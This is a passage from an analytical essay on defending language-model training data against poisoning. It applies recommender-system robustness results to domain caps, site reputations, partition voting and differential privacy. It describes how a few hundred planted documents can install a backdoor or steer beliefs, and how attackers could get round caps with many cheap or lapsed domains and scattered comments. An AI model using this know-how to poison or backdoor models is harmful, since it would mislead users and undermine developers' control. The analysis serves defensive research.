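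A rater can therefore never do more harm than the good they have already done plus *c*/*n*. With *n* fakes, the net damage is at most *c*, however small the share of honest raters. Someone who only repeats the current prediction changes nothing and earns nothing. Resnick and Sami also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

Suppose predictions run from 0 to 1, error is the squared difference, and the starting allowance is 0.01. A new rater's opinion would move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. If the recipient hated the item, the squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25, so the limiter lets the prediction rise only to about 0.51. If the recipient loved the item, the rater's allowance would roughly double to 0.02. After seven successes, the rater could make the full change. The allowance would have to start at 0.0001 to guard against a hundred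 times as many fakes, and the rater would then need about fourteen successes.

The number of successes grows slowly because the allowance keeps doubling. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*). They later showed that any scheme with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard about that much from every genuine rater. Until someone has rated many items, no algorithm can reliably tell an informed rater from one who is guessing, so a scheme has to restrict both, and one that withstood an unlimited number of fakes would have to ignore everybody.

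The guarantee relies on what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy, and it covers only a rating's immediate effect on the next prediction. An attacker who knows the algorithm could enter ratings that do little immediate harm but distort later predictions.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) report that a system called DSybil can defend against an unlimited number of fake identities over time, with a guarantee that holds under the worst attack. DSybil relies on the fact that a few honest people vote far more than the rest. It also checks whether the trusted voters on an item already provide enough guidance before it looks for more. Resnick and Sami's result on unlimited fakes is compatible with this because it applies to schemes that have to work without such help.

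### Guarantees for averages and groups

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found a bound that doesn't require tracking anyone's reputation. It covers linear algorithms. When such an algorithm trains on honest and fake profiles together, the result is a weighted average of what it would have learned from each set alone. If a share *r* of the profiles is fake and a user has rated *n* products, then:

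*average distortion* ≤ (1/*n*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions made with and without the fakes. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Distortion shrinks as the user rates more products, because her ratings make it clearer that she resembles the honest profiles. The bound holds even if the attackers cooperate and know every genuine rating.

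If 10% of the profiles are fake, about 21 ratings from a user are enough to keep the average accuracy loss in like-or-dislike predictions to five percentage points. If half are fake, the same formula gives about 139 ratings.

Yan and Van Roy tested three algorithms on ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users. Fake profiles made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles and promoted half of the films. A linear algorithm and one that becomes nearly linear with enough data stayed within the bound, while a nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The nearest-neighbour method also made the largest errors for users with long histories, so there was no trade-off between robustness and accuracy in this comparison. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system.

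The bound doesn't protect any particular product, as Yan and Van Roy acknowledge, and a seller usually wants to promote only one. Multiplying both sides by *n* shows that the total distortion over a user's history can be as high as ln(1/(1 − *r*)). With 10% fakes, that is enough to move one film's prediction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if the other predictions stay the same.

The bound also depends on the user behaving as the honest data would predict. Even if language models were linear in this sense, the bound would not cover backdoors, because a trigger can be text that no honest user writes.

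*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, even if most accounts are hostile. In the recommender version, the group does nearly as well as if it had known from the start which items were worth choosing. If users make *k* decisions each on average, the loss that each dishonest account causes the group grows no faster than *k*^(2/3). A thousand times as many decisions therefore cause at most about a hundred times the loss, so the loss per decision falls. No protocol can reduce the growth rate below *k*^(1/2).

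Accounts that are easy to create weaken this guarantee too. The bound on the loss per honest user is inversely proportional to the share of honest accounts, so it is a hundred times higher when 1% of accounts are honest than when all of them are. The protocol also needs verifiable identities and a report on how each choice turned out. It accepts or rejects suggestions but does not rank them, so it is a poor fit for a site that has to choose the best of hundreds of similar products.

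### Web text rarely comes with feedback

A reputation system collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior, according to an early definition cited in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). A film site gets this feedback whenever someone rates a film. An influence limiter for web text would have no such feedback to update its allowances with, because nobody returns to a comment that praises Airbus over Boeing to record whether the praise was deserved.

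A developer could measure whether training on a website's text helps a model predict a set of trusted documents, then give more weight to sites that help. This would require attribution methods that work on a whole corpus, and existing methods are not accurate enough to find a few planted documents among billions.

Even perfect attribution would miss backdoors, because the trusted documents wouldn't contain the trigger and so the planted text would never count as harmful. An attacker could publish useful articles to build up a site's allowance, then plant the backdoor without losing any of it. In a recommender, by contrast, the recipient's later ratings would use up the attacker's allowance.

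Trusted documents would help against belief steering only if they contained the right answer. That is feasible for medical facts, which reference works cover, but not for a preference between two car makers. Obscure products are the easiest subjects to manipulate and the least likely to appear in any trusted collection.

### Caps and reputations for websites

A developer can cap how many documents or tokens come from one domain without needing any feedback. But a cap strict enough to stop a backdoor would ruin the corpus. A limit of two documents per domain would remove nearly all of Wikipedia, yet the Pravda network, with more than 190 sites, could still supply about 380 documents, more than the 250 that installed a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

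Caps are more useful against an attack that needs a fixed share of the corpus. The belief-steering campaign in the earlier cost estimate required 100 million tokens. If each domain could supply at most 100,000 tokens, the attacker would need 1,000 domains, which would cost about $10,000 a year at roughly $10 each. The attacker would also have to get the sites crawled and the pages past the filters. The expense and effort would stop some individuals but not a government.

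Cheap identities therefore weaken a cap without making it useless. The total an attacker can contribute is the cap multiplied by the number of identities, just as the influence limiter's guarantee covers only the number of fakes the operator planned for. A developer could make useful identities harder to acquire by giving new domains little weight until they have been online for several years. Attackers could respond by buying lapsed domains with a long history, as Carlini and colleagues did in their tests.

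An attacker can avoid the cap altogether by commenting on other people's websites. If they spread 250 comments over 250 domains, the cap counts each one toward the site that hosts it. A limit on a publisher's own sites also doesn't cover copies elsewhere, which made up most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues traced. A cap per author would suit comments better, but web text rarely includes reliable information about who wrote it.

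Developers already give some sources more weight than others. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its Common Crawl text. This weighting takes little effort and favours edited text. It also makes the favoured sources more rewarding to attack, because GPT-3 would have trained on a malicious Wikipedia edit in that corpus about 3.4 times.

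Calculating reputations from links between websites would recreate the problem that O'Donovan and Smyth found, because fake sites can link to each other. Starting from a short list of trusted sites would help, much as the known-genuine profiles did. But Wikipedia articles have cited the Pravda network's sites, so those sites would gain some of Wikipedia's reputation.

### Separate models that vote

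Partition voting gives a guarantee without feedback or identities. The developer divides the training documents into groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote on the answer. A planted document affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If 100 models all agree, an attacker has to corrupt at least 50 of them to prevent a majority for the original answer. Levine and Feizi proposed this defence in 2020 as deep partition aggregation and tested it on image classifiers, which choose one label from a short list.

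A language model chooses each token in an answer from many thousands of options. The models would have to vote on every token, so the guarantee for a whole answer is only as strong as the closest vote in it. Each model would also be much smaller, because it would have less data to learn from. The table divides the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 among the models and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Souly and colleagues used.

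| Number of models | Tokens for each | Parameters for each | Planted documents that can't change a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.93 trillion | 300 billion | 0 |
| 10 | 593 billion | 30 billion | 4 |
| 100 | 59 billion | 3 billion | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 billion | 300 million | 499 |

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would need at least 501 models of about 600 million parameters each. Training them would take less computing power than training one large model, since each is small and sees little text. However, hundreds of weak models voting together are less capable than one strong model.

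Splitting the data into a few partitions might still help, even without a guarantee. If a developer split a corpus containing 250 planted documents among ten models, each would see about 25, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. The attacker would need roughly ten times as many documents to corrupt most of the models, which would raise the lowest estimated cost of a backdoor to between €440 and €3,200. This is an inference from experiments on single models.

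Splitting the training data among models that vote doesn't help if an attack depends on the share of planted text, because a random split leaves that share the same in every group. Grouping documents by domain would limit a publisher to one vote per site, but comments scattered over many sites would still reach every model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a single piece of training data can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data a program uses, but the same limit applies to a poisoner. For any behaviour the model might show:

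*P*(with the piece) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(without it) + *δ*

Here *P* is the probability of the behaviour, and the developer chooses *ε* and *δ*. Smaller values give stronger protection. In practice, the training program limits how far each example can move the parameters in one step, then adds random noise to hide each example's remaining influence.

Developers have tried this in pretraining. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has an *ε* of 2 and a *δ* of about one in ten billion, and it covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Differential privacy made the model considerably less capable, and Google judged it to be about as capable as ordinary models from some five years earlier.

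With an *ε* of 2, one planted sequence can make a behaviour at most about 7.4 times as likely, ignoring *δ*. Two sequences can make it up to about 55 times as likely, because the factors multiply. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fill at least 410 sequences, which raises the bound to at least e to the power of 820, too large to restrict anything. To limit a whole source, the developer would have to treat all the text from one website as one piece of data, which takes much more noise and still wouldn't stop comments spread over hundreds of sites.

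The actual protection may be much stronger than the proof guarantees. A training method that barely responds to any one example probably needs to see a phrase many times before it learns it, so 250 documents might not be enough to install a backdoor. But the method doesn't distinguish planted documents from honest ones, which is also why Resnick and Sami's limiter has to discard good ratings. If 250 planted documents about an obscure product have little effect on a model, 250 honest ones probably will too.
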